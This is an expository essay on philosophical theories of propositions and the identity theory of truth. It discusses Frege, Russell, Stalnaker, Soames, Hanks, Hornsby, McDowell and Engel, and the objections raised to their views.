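Russell thought that propositions contain the very things they are about. He told Frege in a letter that Mont Blanc itself, "in spite of all its snowfields", is part of what we assert when we say that it is more than 4,000 metres high. The American philosopher David Kaplan revived this picture in the 1970s, and Scott Soames and Nathan Salmon developed it into a theory in the 1980s. In their notation, the proposition that Hesperus is bright is

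⟨Venus, being bright⟩.

Two sentences express the same Russellian proposition when they have the same structure and their words stand for the same things. The arithmetic pair expresses two propositions, because Fermat's Last Theorem involves powers and "2 + 2 = 4" does not. But the planet pair expresses only one, since "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both contribute Venus. So anyone who believes that Hesperus is bright also believes that Phosphorus is bright, even if she sincerely denies it.

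Salmon accepts this consequence and defends it in much of his book *Frege's Puzzle* (1986). Roughly, he thinks that a person can encounter one proposition in two guises and fail to recognise it. That explains her denial, but guises now explain much of what Frege used senses to explain. Names without bearers cause a further problem. In the nineteenth century some astronomers believed in a planet called Vulcan, closer to the Sun than Mercury. There is no such planet, so "Vulcan is hot" supplies no object to fill the place that Venus filled in the earlier proposition. Yet the astronomers seem to have believed something false.

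### Sets of possible worlds

In the 1960s and 1970s many philosophers preferred a simpler account, which Robert Stalnaker defended. On this account, a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The proposition that Canberra is the capital of Australia contains every world in which Canberra is the capital, and it is true if the actual world is one of them. Logical relations between propositions are then relations between sets. P entails Q if every world in P is also in Q. "P and Q" contains the worlds that P and Q share, and "not P" contains the worlds outside P.

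Two sentences express the same proposition if they are true in exactly the same worlds. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiß" meet this condition. The planet pair also meets it if both names refer to Venus in every world, since the two sentences are then never true separately. This result is less welcome, and the arithmetic pair leads to a worse one. Both of its sentences are true in every possible world, as are all other mathematical truths, so they all express the same proposition.

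The problem also affects beliefs about geography. Let C be the set of worlds in which Canberra is the capital, and let F be the set of worlds in which Fermat's Last Theorem is true. F contains every world, so the worlds in both C and F are just the worlds in C. "Canberra is the capital and Fermat's Last Theorem is true" therefore expresses the same proposition as "Canberra is the capital", and the pupil already believes that proposition.

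Stalnaker replies that people who seem ignorant of mathematics are really ignorant about sentences. The pupil believes the one necessary proposition, but doesn't know that the sentence stating Fermat's theorem expresses it. This is plausible for someone who cannot read the notation, but much less so for the mathematicians before Wiles, who understood every symbol and still didn't know whether the theorem was true. Other philosophers have added impossible worlds, in which some truths of mathematics fail, so that the sets of worlds can differ. Soames argued in the 1980s that this leaves overwhelming difficulties, because sentences with quite different structures would still express the same proposition.

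### Types of mental act

Soames later changed his mind about what propositions are, and he and Peter Hanks now hold that they are types of act. When someone thinks that Venus is bright, she predicates brightness of Venus, that is, she represents it as bright. Her act on Tuesday evening is a token of a type that other people can also perform, and the proposition is that type. Michael Dummett compared this with humming a tune. Many people can hum the same tune, and none of them needs a special faculty to make contact with it.

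This account is attractive because it explains how a proposition can be about anything. Frege's account says that thinkers represent the world by grasping thoughts that already represent it, but it doesn't explain how the thoughts do so. Soames and Hanks instead hold that the type represents things only in a derivative sense, because thinkers represent them, much as a sonata is discordant because its performances are.

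Two sentences express the same proposition when their users perform acts of the same type, but one act belongs to many types. A person who says "Hesperus is bright" predicates brightness of Venus and, more narrowly, predicates it using the name "Hesperus". Someone who says "Phosphorus is bright" performs an act of the broader type but not the narrower one. Hanks counts both types as propositions, so the sentences share one proposition and differ in another. Soames also distinguishes propositions by the way a person thinks of an object, even when the propositions represent the world in the same way. The arithmetic pair always involves different acts. Counting so many types as propositions, as Hanks does, has odd results, such as a proposition that consists of referring to Hillary Clinton by name while drawing a shape and predicating eloquence of her.

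Truths that nobody has thought of are a more serious problem. If a type gets its truth conditions from its tokens, a type without tokens should have no truth conditions. Hanks answers that anyone who performed the act would do something true or false. But some mathematical truths may be too complicated for any finite mind to think, in which case the act isn't possible. Soames allows a proposition to be true in a world where it does not exist, which many philosophers find as hard to accept as Frege's third realm.

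Sentences that contain other sentences are a problem for Hanks in particular, because he thinks predicating a property commits the speaker. Someone who says "Sydney is the capital or Canberra is" does not commit herself to Sydney being the capital. Hanks says the word "or" cancels the commitment. But it must not cancel the truth conditions of "Sydney is the capital", since the truth of the whole sentence depends on them. In his theory, the commitment and the truth conditions both come from the act of predicating.

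This approach assumes that propositions represent things and that this needs explaining. In *Representation and structure in the theory of propositions*, Speaks (2012) questions whether they represent anything. If the proposition that snow is white is a way for things to be, then sentences and beliefs represent the world as being that way, but the proposition itself doesn't represent anything, just as the property of being white doesn't. Trenton Merricks agrees that propositions represent but denies that we can explain how. He points out that Soames and Hanks don't explain predication either, so they may only have replaced an unexplained fact about propositions with an unexplained fact about people.

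The table gives the results for both pairs.

| Account | What a proposition is | "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" | "2 + 2 = 4" and Fermat's Last Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frege's thoughts | a structure of senses | different | different |
| Russellian propositions | a structure of objects, properties and relations | same | different |
| Sets of possible worlds | the set of worlds in which the sentence is true | same, if both names are rigid | same |
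| Types of mental act | a type of act, such as predicating brightness of Venus | same for broad types, different for narrow ones | different |

Judged by the table, Frege's view is the best account of what people believe, with act types close behind. It is no defect that the planet pair comes out the same if we only want to know how the world has to be for a sentence to be true, because Venus has to be the same way for either sentence to be true. Max Cresswell's theory of the 1980s uses sets of worlds as truth-bearers and, in many reports of belief, finer structures as the things believed. This is consistent, but it gives up the idea, which Lewis doubted, that what we believe is always the thing that is true or false.

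### A proposition and a list

Frege's thoughts and Russellian propositions have parts, so a proposition must differ from a list of its parts. The list "Canberra, being the capital of Australia" is neither true nor false, but the proposition with those parts is true. The same parts can also form different propositions. "Sydney is larger than Canberra" and "Canberra is larger than Sydney" involve the same two cities and the same relation, but only one is true. Philosophers call this the problem of the unity of the proposition.

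Adding another part does not help. If we try to join Canberra to the property with a relation of having, we get a longer list: Canberra, having, being the capital of Australia. The notation ⟨Venus, being bright⟩ doesn't solve the problem either, because it stands for an ordered pair, and ordered pairs are not usually true or false. We could also have reversed the pair, and nothing about Venus makes either order the right one.

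Frege answered that some senses are incomplete. The sense of "is bright" has a gap, which the sense of "Hesperus" fills, so the two need nothing else to hold them together. This answer works only if we can understand what it means for an abstract sense to have a gap, but Frege could offer little more than the metaphor.

In *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903), Russell held that the verb unifies a proposition. When we analyse "A differs from B", we find A, difference and B, but a list of these is not the proposition. In the proposition, he wrote, difference "actually relates A and B". This distinguishes the proposition from the list, but it seems to rule out false propositions. If being larger actually related Canberra to Sydney, Canberra would be larger than Sydney, and it isn't. Russell has described what would make the proposition true, and no such thing exists when the proposition is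 false.

King's more recent theory avoids this by using language to connect the parts of a proposition. Canberra and the property of being the capital are connected because some language has a sentence that puts a name for the city together with a phrase for the property, and speakers take that arrangement to ascribe the property to the city. The sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" connects Sydney to the same property in the same way, even though Sydney is not the capital, so there can be false propositions. The drawback is that, on this theory, there were no propositions before there were languages.

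### False propositions

In lectures before Christmas 1910, G. E. Moore thought it plain that propositions exist. After Christmas he had doubts, because when a man has a false belief, what he believes seems to be something that is not there. Russell had similar doubts. According to van der Schaar's *Russell on Judgment and the Judging Subject* (2025), after 1905 Russell identified true propositions with facts, as the identity theory does, and rejected false ones. A false proposition would have to exist in the world independently of anybody's mistake, and Russell felt that there could be no falsehood without minds.

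Belief could then no longer be a relation between a person and a proposition, because there would be nothing for a mistaken person to be related to. Russell's example, in *Truth and Falsehood*, a chapter of his 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*, is Othello's false belief that Desdemona loves Cassio. If Othello's belief were a relation to Desdemona's love for Cassio, that love would have to exist, and the belief would be true. Russell proposed that Othello is related to several things at once. Some relations need more than two terms: York is between London and Edinburgh, and nothing could be between if there were only two places. Believing, he thought, is like that, and here it relates four terms. We can write this as

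believes(Othello, Desdemona, loving, Cassio).

Othello, Desdemona, loving and Cassio all exist, so there is no need for a false proposition. Believing joins these four terms, so in Russell's metaphor believing is the cement and loving is only one of the bricks. The belief would be true if there were also a complex in which loving was the cement and joined Desdemona to Cassio. There is no such complex, so Othello is wrong. Truth is therefore a correspondence between a belief and a fact, and a false belief does not need anything to correspond to.

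Russell's solution makes beliefs the truth-bearers. He openly accepted the drawback that a world of mere matter would contain facts but no truths. If he is right, the argument from rocks in a mindless world must be wrong, and the halves of "If Sydney is the capital, Parliament sits beside the harbour" are neither true nor false when nobody believes them.

### Wittgenstein's objection

Russell's former tutor G. F. Stout pointed out in 1911 that the terms of a false belief still have an order. Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio, but he could have believed that Cassio loves Desdemona, and the four terms would have been the same. Russell answered that the act of judging puts them in order. But the terms are the actual people and the actual relation of loving. Stout objected that if Othello's judgement arranged these in the right way, it would make Desdemona love Cassio.

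Wittgenstein objected in 1913 that Russell's theory does not rule out judging nonsense. The theory allows believing to relate the same four terms in the order Othello, loving, Desdemona, Cassio, which would be a belief that loving Desdemonas Cassio. Nobody can believe that, because there is nothing there to believe. *Propositions, Truth, and Belief* quotes Wittgenstein's demand that a certain disjunction must follow directly from the judgement, without any other premiss. If Othello judges that Desdemona loves Cassio, it must follow that either she loves him or she does not. On Russell's theory this doesn't follow, because the judgement only relates four things. We have to add that loving is a relation and that Desdemona and Cassio are the kind of things it can relate.

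Russell tried to repair the theory in an unfinished manuscript of that year. He added a further term, the logical form "something has some relation to something", to show how the others fit together. But the form is itself another term, so something would have to connect it with Desdemona, loving and Cassio.

Historians disagree about what the objection proved. On one influential reading, due to Sommerville and Griffin, Russell was arguing in a circle, because he needed his theory of types, which sorts entities into levels, to exclude nonsense, but had meant to base that theory on his account of judgement. Stevens, in *Re-examining Russell's Paralysis*, thinks that this reading misunderstands the theory of types. Hanks (2007), in *How Wittgenstein defeated Russell's multiple relation theory of judgment*, argues that the objection is really the unity problem again. This seems right. Suppose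 we let Russell stipulate that only people can go in two of the places and only a relation between people in the other. That excludes "Loving Desdemonas Cassio", but it still leaves only a list of suitable things, which isn't true or false.

By 1918 Russell admitted that the verb "loves" has to join Desdemona to Cassio in some way even when the belief is false. He never found a satisfactory version of his multiple relation theory, and he gave it up in 1919. A few philosophers have since revived it. *The Multiple Relation Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats Friederike Moltmann's version as the most detailed. Moltmann accepts propositions, but as things derived from our attitudes, and she doesn't think that believing is a relation to a proposition.

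### Doing without propositions

Nominalists about propositions think that propositions do not exist and that we talk as if they did for convenience. There is some grammatical evidence for this view. If "I insist that it will snow" described a relation between me and a proposition, "I insist the proposition that it will snow" should at least make sense, but it does not. A. N. Prior suggested dividing such sentences differently. In "Simon believes that Sharon is funny", the phrase "believes that" takes a name on its left and a sentence on its right, so the words after "that" do not name anything. Robert Trueman has developed this view, on which the content of Simon's belief is the truth condition of a sentence and not a further object.

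Stephen Yablo compares talk of propositions with figures of speech. We can tell someone where the town of Crotone is by pretending that Italy is a boot, and the information is correct although Italy isn't a boot. Similarly, we may use "What she believes is true" to convey something real about her and the world even if there is no thing that she believes. On this view, the Metaphysics 101 argument seems so harmless because its steps are fine as figures of speech. But the view also makes every belief report literally false, including "The pupil believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia".

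Thomas Hofweber tries to avoid that result by distinguishing two uses of "some" and "there is". If I remember that Fred admires a fictional detective but have forgotten which, I can say "Fred admires some detective". This is true because Fred admires Sherlock Holmes, but it doesn't imply that Holmes exists. Similarly, "There is something that Charles and Thomas both believe" could be true without implying that propositions exist. Hofweber must then explain how "Charles believes that cats purr" can be true if "that cats purr" refers to nothing.

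Stephen Schiffer partly agrees with the nominalists. He thinks that propositions exist, and that we do not make the basic principles about them true by saying or thinking that they are true. But he also thinks that there is no more to propositions than our concept of them guarantees, so we can know about them just by taking part in a practice of talking and thinking. From "Snow is white" we may infer "The proposition that snow is white is true", which is enough to show that there is such a proposition. This does not explain why that abstract object is true exactly when snow is white.

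A nominalist also has to account for the inferences and generalisations that made propositions attractive. If the witness said that the car was blue, "Everything the witness said is true" lets us conclude that it was. Prior's grammar can handle this inference if we allow "everything" to stand in for sentences as well as names. "Some truths will never be put into words" is harder to account for, because Hofweber's harmless "some" gets its meaning from its connection with particular sentences, such as the one about Holmes. Our language has no such sentence for a truth about a real number that none of its expressions single out.

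## The identity theory: true thoughts are facts

The pupil thinks that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and it is a fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia. A correspondence theorist distinguishes what the pupil thinks from the fact that it matches. Strawson already found this distinction hard to maintain. An identity theorist holds that what the pupil thinks is the fact.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity Theory of Truth* gives the theory in its general form. What a declarative sentence expresses is true just if it is identical with a fact, and a fact is a way things are. Several recent identity theorists prefer to speak of thinkables. The philosopher John McDowell introduced this word for what someone can think, as distinct from her thinking it. A thinkable is a thought in Frege's sense, under a name that nobody will mistake for an event in somebody's head.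 The theory then becomes:

All true thinkables are facts.

"Sydney is the capital of Australia" also expresses a thinkable. The sentence is false because that thinkable isn't a fact, not because it fails to match one. Nor do we have to find a fact to pair with each true thinkable. Methven, in *Sense and the Identity Conception of Truth*, compares the claim that all true thinkables are facts to the claim that all messy dogs are mutts. Nobody who accepts the claim about dogs then asks which mutt a particular messy dog is identical to.

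### Facts that nobody could think

The claim that all true thinkables are facts allows for other facts as well. Its converse, that all facts are true thinkables, is false if there is even one fact that no thinker could grasp. Plausible examples are facts about individual real numbers that we cannot single out in words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore defines the identity theory by the first claim alone. Few identity theorists have been so careful. Richard Cartwright, who published the first modern discussion in 1987, included both claims. Jennifer Hornsby (1997) in effect does the same when she holds, in *Truth: The Identity Theory*, that true thinkables are the same as facts.

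Hornsby defends this by taking a broad view of what is thinkable. A theorist interpreting a future language, whose speakers have scientific concepts that we lack, would learn facts from them that she cannot now express. There are therefore facts beyond anything that people can think today, and they are still thinkables. This is a good answer to the complaint that the theory limits the world to what we can think. It is less helpful with the real numbers, since future speakers will have finite minds too. Methven discusses a number c that no finite mind can grasp, and the apparent truth that c is not Julius Caesar. Methven replies that whether there are truths of that form remains an open question in the philosophy of mathematics. An identity theorist can avoid this question by claiming only that all true thoughts are facts, and not that all facts are true thoughts.

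### Thoughts, Russellian propositions or both

The theory comes in different versions because philosophers disagree about what sentences express. On the Fregean version, facts are true thoughts, made up of senses. The fact that Canberra is the capital contains a way of thinking of Canberra, but not the city. On the Russellian version, facts are true Russellian propositions, and the city itself is part of the fact. So "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" state two facts on the Fregean version but only one on the Russellian.

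Richard Gaskin combines them. In his view, a sentence expresses a thought and, through that thought, refers to a Russellian proposition. True thoughts are identical with facts of one kind, and true Russellian propositions are identical with facts of another. There are then two facts where we had supposed there was one. Someone who finds that extravagant can reserve the word "fact" for one kind and call the other fact-like.

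An identity theorist cannot identify a true Fregean thought with a fact that contains a city, because the thought does not contain one. Critics have accused McDowell and Hornsby of this confusion. Both reject the charge and say that facts, as they understand them, belong with senses.

Julian Dodd named two of these positions the robust and modest identity theories in *An Identity Theory of Truth* (2000), where he defends the modest one. On the robust theory, facts have objects and properties as constituents, so a true proposition is, in Dodd's words, "a chunk of reality". On the modest theory, facts are true thoughts in Frege's sense, and the parts of a thought are related to things in the world, but the thought as a whole is not.

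### From Bradley to Hornsby

Stewart Candlish gave the theory its name in 1989, in an article on the British idealist F. H. Bradley. In *The False Modesty of the Identity Theory of Truth*, Engel (2001) recounts Bradley's argument that if truth differed from reality in any way, it would be defective as truth. But Bradley also took reality to be a single coherent whole, with which no isolated judgement could coincide, so on his view even "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true only to a degree. Engel thinks that Bradley's theory collapses into a coherence theory, on which a judgement is true because of how it fits with others.

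G. E. Moore attacked Bradley in *The Nature of Judgment* (1899) and arrived at a quite different identity theory. He held that a proposition consists "not of words, nor yet of thoughts, but of concepts", and by concepts he meant things that are what they are whether or not anyone thinks of them. Someone who says "This rose is red" asserts a connection between such concepts, not between ideas in her mind. Moore rejected the suggestion that a proposition is true when the combination of concepts in it exists, because 2 + 2 = 4 whether or not there are two of anything, and because the proposition that defined truth in this way would itself have to be true. He concluded that we recognise truth immediately and cannot define it. Because he held that the world too is "formed of concepts", true propositions on his view "just are facts", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Edward Moore*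 puts it, and do not represent pieces of the world. Moore admitted that this must appear paradoxical.

Russell held a similar view for a few years. In 1904 he wrote that some propositions are simply true and others false, just as some roses are red and others white. But he worried that this made our preference for truth "a mere unaccountable prejudice", since nobody is obliged to prefer red roses. Ramsey (1927) reports that Russell gave the view up because of this mysterious difference between truth and falsehood and his doubts about false propositions.

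In "The Thought" (1918), Frege wrote that a fact is a thought that is true. Heck (2012) notes that by a thought Frege did not mean a mental episode. Engel doubts that Frege was an identity theorist, because if facts belonged to the world they would be references, whereas thoughts are senses. But Frege could have counted facts among the senses, which is the natural way to read his remark.

The theory then had few defenders until McDowell's *Mind and World* (1994). He wrote that one can think that spring has begun, and that very thing, that spring has begun, can be the case. Hornsby developed this remark into an alternative to other theories of truth.

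### Frege's argument against correspondence

Hornsby thinks the identity theory is worth considering to the extent that correspondence theories are worth avoiding, so a great deal depends on the arguments against correspondence. The best known is in "The Thought". Frege mentions that one can test a banknote by comparing it with a genuine one through a stereoscope, but that it would be ridiculous to compare a gold coin with a twenty-mark note in this way. Similarly, an idea could match a thing perfectly only if the thing were an idea too. The argument has five steps:

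1. If truth is correspondence, complete truth is complete correspondence.
2. Things that correspond completely coincide, so they are one thing and not two.
3. But on the correspondence theory, the idea and the reality must be distinct.
4. So no idea corresponds completely to reality, and none is completely true.
5. What is only half true is untrue, so nothing is true.

Some things are true, so truth is not correspondence. Hornsby also concludes that if truth were a relation to reality at all, it would have to be identity, because any other relation would leave truth incomplete.

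Frege considers the obvious reply, that two things can match without matching in every respect. The number on a theatre ticket matches the number on a seat perfectly, even though a ticket is nothing like a seat. But if truth were correspondence in some particular respect, Frege argues, then to decide whether an idea was true we would have to ask whether it corresponded to reality in that respect. We would then be asking whether it is true that the idea corresponds in this way, "and the game would begin again".

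Readers have usually taken this as a regress, in which each question about truth leads to another. Michael Dummett and Wolfgang Künne, among others, object that Frege confuses what it is for a thought to be true with what we have to discover to know that it is true. It may be true that Canberra is the capital of Australia, true that this is true, and so on forever, but we can settle the first question without settling the rest.

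Methven thinks the argument is better understood as one about circularity, and rebuilds it as a dilemma. Suppose somebody proposes that a claim is true if and only if it has a certain property, φ. To find out whether Fermat's Last Theorem has φ, we must either prove the theorem or use some other method. If we have to prove it, we are only finding out whether it is true, and φ is a new word for truth. If another method works, we could establish the theorem without a proof, and even settle questions of geography without looking at any places, by detecting φ, which Methven calls a nonsense.

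The second half of the dilemma is indeed nonsense, but a correspondence theorist can accept the first. She can say that a proof is how we discover that the theorem corresponds to a fact, and that her theory explains what truth consists in, not a second way of checking for it. Methven concludes that her theory is then a platitude. But that depends on whether facts are anything more than true thinkables, which is what she and the identity theorist disagree about.

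If the argument works, it rules out every definition of truth, including "truth is identity with a fact". Hornsby accepts this. She does not offer the identity theory as a definition, and agrees with Frege that truth is probably indefinable.

### The same that-clause

Another argument starts from what could make it true that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Canberra alone could not, because the city might have existed without being the capital. The city and the property of being the capital are not enough either, since both might have existed while some other city had the property. We seem to need the fact that Canberra is the capital. But we use the same words, "that Canberra is the capital", for this fact and for the true proposition. This suggests that the fact and the true proposition are one thing, which the correspondence theorist has mistaken for two.

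The argument is suggestive but not conclusive. "The probability that it will rain" also contains a that-clause, but a probability is a number, not a proposition. People also rarely call facts true, though they call propositions true. Methven replies that "That fact is true" sounds odd only because it is redundant, and that "That fact is not true" sounds far worse. The history of the word "fact" is weak evidence either way. Austin claimed that people began to use it with that-clauses only in the eighteenth century, but Methven found an example from 1617 in the *Oxford English Dictionary*.

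A correspondence theorist can also deny that truth-makers match truths one to one, as David Armstrong did. "There is at least one black swan", for example, has as many truth-makers as there are black swans, and a single truth-maker can make many different claims true. If so, truth-makers are not true propositions, whatever we call them. This seems the right reply for a correspondence theorist, but Armstrong's facts are then no longer what people ordinarily mean when they say "It's a fact that there are black swans", so he cannot appeal to ordinary talk of facts to support his theory. The slingshot argument does not undermine Hornsby's facts, because she distinguishes them as finely as thinkables and so need not accept that we can replace one description of a thing with another without changing the fact.

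### "It is true because it is a fact"

Correspondence theorists usually want facts to explain truth. Suppose the pupil asks why it is true that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and her teacher answers, "Because it's a fact." The teacher seems only to have repeated that it is true. If the fact were distinct from the true thought and made it true, her answer should at least begin to explain why it is true.

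Some statements with "because" are acceptable even though both halves describe the same situation. In Künne's example, a man is your first cousin because one of his parents is a brother or sister of one of yours. An identity theorist can answer that this statement defines the word "cousin". "It is true because it is a fact" doesn't define anything, and the correspondence theorist meant it to explain how a piece of the world makes a proposition true.

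The pupil could get a better answer. Methven observes that if someone asks why it is a fact that snow is white, we can tell her why snow is white. In the same way, the teacher could explain that Sydney and Melbourne were rivals and that the new capital was a compromise. That answer is about Australian politics, and neither truth nor correspondence comes into it. (It also sounds quite natural to say that the proposition is true because Canberra is the capital, but not the other way round, which causes trouble for the identity theorist over what depends on what.)

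If the identity theorist is right, thinkables have no truth-makers. Nothing makes itself true, so a truth-maker would have to be distinct from the thinkable it made true, and on her theory there is no such distinct thing.

### No gap between thought and the world

Identity theorists also have a positive motive. If our thoughts were true because they matched something outside what we can think, it would be hard to see how thinking could put us in touch with that thing, or why we should care about the match. McDowell tries to remove this worry by denying that there is a gap between true thoughts and facts. When someone thinks truly, he says, "what one thinks is what is the case", so no relation of correspondence is needed to connect the two. He says much the same about perception. If a tourist in Canberra sees that it is raining, and her eyes are not deceiving her, what she takes in is that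 it is raining, and that is also how things are.

This may sound like idealism, the view that the world depends on minds. Hornsby answers that she identifies facts with what is thinkable, not with anybody's thinking of it. It can be a fact that there are rocks even if nobody has ever thought so. The theory would be idealist if "thought" meant people's thinking, because there could then be no facts without thinkers, and a world without minds would be impossible.

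Sher (2013), in *Introduction to and Commentary on Jennifer Hornsby's 'Truth: The Identity Theory'*, objects that Hornsby has taken only half of what McDowell offers. McDowell also insists that the world must constrain our thinking from outside, and that without this constraint thought would be a "frictionless spinning in a void". For Sher, getting something right takes both a gap between a mind and a world independent of it, and success in closing that gap. Identity theorists describe the success but leave out the constraint. Sher acknowledges that Hornsby believes in an independent world, but objects, correctly, that this belief plays no part in Hornsby's theory of truth. Hornsby could answer that a theory of truth need not also explain how we come to know things. But in that case, the lack of a gap between true thoughts and facts does not help explain how we come to know about the world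 outside our minds.

### The dispute over modesty

Engel argues that every version of the identity theory is either implausible or trivial. One version identifies true thoughts with facts, understood as things in the world. The thought that spring has begun can be true or false. If the fact that spring has begun can also obtain or fail to obtain, then it exists even in January as a merely possible fact, and the thought is true only when that fact obtains. We then have to explain what obtaining is, so we have made no progress in explaining truth. If a fact cannot fail to obtain, then someone who mistakenly thinks in January that spring has begun does not have the same sort of thing in mind as someone who correctly thinks so in April, and it becomes doubtful that the mistaken person has a thought at all. Negative facts would give the mistaken thought something to be identical with, but Engel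 finds them too strange to accept.

Engel thinks that if we begin instead with thoughts and say that the world consists of them, we return to idealism and to Bradley. If we avoid both, we are left with the remark that a claim is true if and only if it is identical with a fact. Engel agrees with this, but he regards it as another way of saying that "P" is true if and only if P, which does not require an identity theory.

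McDowell replied in a 2005 note, "The True Modesty of an Identity Conception of Truth". He wrote that true thinkables belong "just as much to the world as to minds", and that what is the case belongs just as much to minds as to the world. Engel's argument requires us to choose a direction in which to read the identity, and McDowell held that it should not even seem that we have to. The charge of triviality did not embarrass him, since he had called the identity a truism from the beginning and thought that "theory" could sound too grand for it. He thought the truism was useful as a reminder for people who lose sight of it when they start to imagine a gap between thought and the world.

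In his rejoinder, *The Unimportance of Being Modest*, Engel (2005) says that McDowell presupposes that facts are true propositions, and that such a minimal view cannot explain why truth is a norm, something we ought to aim at. The first point is fair. "Some truths are not facts" is absurd in ordinary English, but Armstrong doesn't use "fact" in the ordinary way, so a truism about the ordinary word cannot refute him. McDowell and Hornsby also claim that truth does not require facts in Armstrong's sense. That claim is not a truism, and its strength depends on the arguments against correspondence.

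Dodd's modest theory has a different difficulty. He thinks the world consists of the things our thoughts are about, and objects that Hornsby's world includes the true thought that a book is red but not the book itself. His own theory puts the book in the world and the thought outside it. But as Methven points out, Dodd should then be able to say what the book must be like for the thought to be a fact, and a correspondence theorist can readily supply that account. Methven would give up the division between a realm of senses and a realm of objects. On Methven's view, a sense is one way among others of thinking about an object, and is inseparable from that object. If that is right, Hornsby's world does include the book, though Methven admits that the idea needs development.

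### The comparison with deflationism

Deflationists hold that there is much less to say about truth than philosophers have supposed. According to Paul Horwich's version, the instances of one schema are enough:

It is true that p if and only if p.

On this view truth has no underlying nature, and we need the word "true" mainly for generalising, as in "Everything the witness said is true". The identity theory is close to this view. Horwich and Hornsby both treat thinkables, or propositions, as the primary truth-bearers and accept every uncontroversial instance of the schema. Neither tries to analyse truth. Dodd accepts both positions and regards them as compatible.

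Hornsby agrees with deflationists that "true" is useful for generalising, but says that someone who asks what truth is wants to know what distinction the word marks, not only what it is convenient for. Methven adds that nobody would want to say that everything the witness said is true unless she could already tell truth from falsehood. Hornsby also points out that the schema is of no use to someone who doesn't understand "that p". To explain those words, she argues, we have to describe how people believe, hope and state things. Following Davidson, she holds that we make sense of what people do partly by judging which of their beliefs are true. If a woman arrives at the airport at half past nine for a plane that left at nine, it helps to know that she falsely believed it left at ten. Hornsby concludes that truth is a norm for creatures who can go right or wrong in thought and speech, and she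 thinks deflationists cannot account for this.

These are good reasons to doubt deflationism, but they have little to do with the identity theory. Engel makes this point, and it is hard to answer. All of Hornsby's distinctive claims come from her account of interpretation, which someone could accept without mentioning facts. A deflationist can also agree that facts are true propositions without giving up deflationism. The identity theory rules out correspondence between thinkables and facts, but it leaves open how much else there is to say about truth.

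### Sentences on the identity theory

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has ever held that true sentences are facts. The view has little appeal, because the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is made of English words and the fact it states is not. The young Wittgenstein came closest when he regarded a sentence as a fact, an arrangement of names, but he thought a different fact made it true.

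An identity theorist can still call the sentence true, but its truth is derivative. It is true in English because it expresses a thinkable that is a fact. Hornsby finds truth for sentences indispensable, because an interpreter needs rules like Tarski's to work out which thinkable a speaker has expressed. Since the sentence and the fact are two different things, an identity theorist can also allow that something in the world makes the sentence true. But she will doubt that this relation should be called "correspondence" if that means that the parts of the sentence match parts of the world. "There are cows" has three words and "Cows exist" has two, but no one supposes that the first needs an extra piece of reality, or that either needs another piece each time we put "really" in front of it.

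Someone who takes sentences to be the truth-bearers and someone who holds the identity theory can therefore agree that the teacher's sentence is true, that the Sydney sentence is false, and that this depends on what the words mean and which city is the capital. They disagree about whether anything besides the sentence is primarily true, and about whether a truth-bearer is true by matching something else.

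## Objections to the identity theory and the replies

Most objections to the identity theory point to a property that only true propositions or only facts seem to have. They rely on Leibniz's Law, the principle that if two names pick out the same thing, whatever is true of it under one name is true of it under the other. Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet, so whatever is true of Hesperus is true of Phosphorus. Likewise, if the true proposition that Canberra is the capital of Australia is a fact, it must have every property that the fact has. Here "proposition" without a label is a neutral term that also covers thinkables.

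### If Parliament had moved to Sydney

G. E. Moore noticed that propositions and facts seem to exist in different possible worlds. Suppose that the Australian Parliament had moved to Sydney in 1950 and left Canberra a country town. We can then argue as follows:

1. In that world, the proposition that Canberra is the capital exists and is false.
2. In that world, the fact that Canberra is the capital does not exist.
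3. So the proposition and the fact are not identical.

An identity theorist might answer that she identifies only true propositions with facts, and that the true proposition doesn't exist in that world either. But the true proposition that Canberra is the capital is just the proposition that Canberra is the capital, which happens to be true. If the proposition exists in that world, so does the true proposition, although it isn't true there.

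The capital of Australia is Canberra, and if Parliament had moved, Canberra would still have existed without being the capital. Nobody concludes from this that the capital of Australia is not Canberra. Richard Cartwright treated facts the same way in 1987. In his example, the fact that there are subways in Boston also exists in worlds where Boston has no subways, but it is not a fact there. On this view, "fact", like "capital", describes a status that a thing could have lacked, so step 2 is false.

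Cartwright added, though the reply doesn't need it, that in one sense the fact that Boston has subways might not have been that fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this is wrong. The comparison with capitals fails here because another city could have been the capital of Australia, but no other fact could have been the fact that Canberra is the capital.

The reply still sounds odd. If someone claimed that Canberra was the capital in the world we imagined, we would answer, "There is no such fact in that world," rather than that there is such a fact but it isn't a fact there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a distinction to explain this. Suppose Socrates is grumpy. He also exists in worlds where he is cheerful, but his grumpiness doesn't. Likewise, the fact that Canberra is the capital exists in worlds where it is not a fact, but its factuality doesn't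 exist there. When we say that there is no such fact, we may mean that there is no such factuality.

This distinction does the identity theorist more harm than good. A factuality exists in exactly the worlds where the proposition is true, so a correspondence theorist can say that this is what she always meant by a "fact", and that it makes the proposition true. It seems better to do without factualities and to treat "There is no such fact" as a loose way of saying "That is not a fact". Cartwright's reply then answers the objection, though it leaves one sentence that sounds strange.

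### The right fact

Stewart Candlish raised a difficulty in 1999 about how to state the theory. One natural definition is that a proposition is true if and only if it is identical with a fact. He objected that it must be identical with the right fact:

1. According to the definition, a proposition is true if it is identical with some fact or other.
2. Even a false proposition might be identical with some fact or other.
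3. So the definition might count false propositions as true.

One view of what facts are supports step 2, which otherwise looks wrong. In Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, a sentence is itself a fact because it is an arrangement of names. The Russellian proposition that Sydney is the capital of Australia is also an arrangement, of a city and a property. If every such arrangement is a fact, this false proposition is identical with a fact, namely itself.

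Beall (2000), in *On the Identity Theory of Truth*, replies that there cannot be wrong facts. By the identity theory's definition of truth, a true proposition is identical with a fact. If two facts were both candidates, each would be identical with the proposition and therefore with the other, so there is exactly one candidate. If someone asks which fact it is, Beall answers that the truth that grass is green is identical with the fact that grass is green, and doesn't know what else the questioner could expect.

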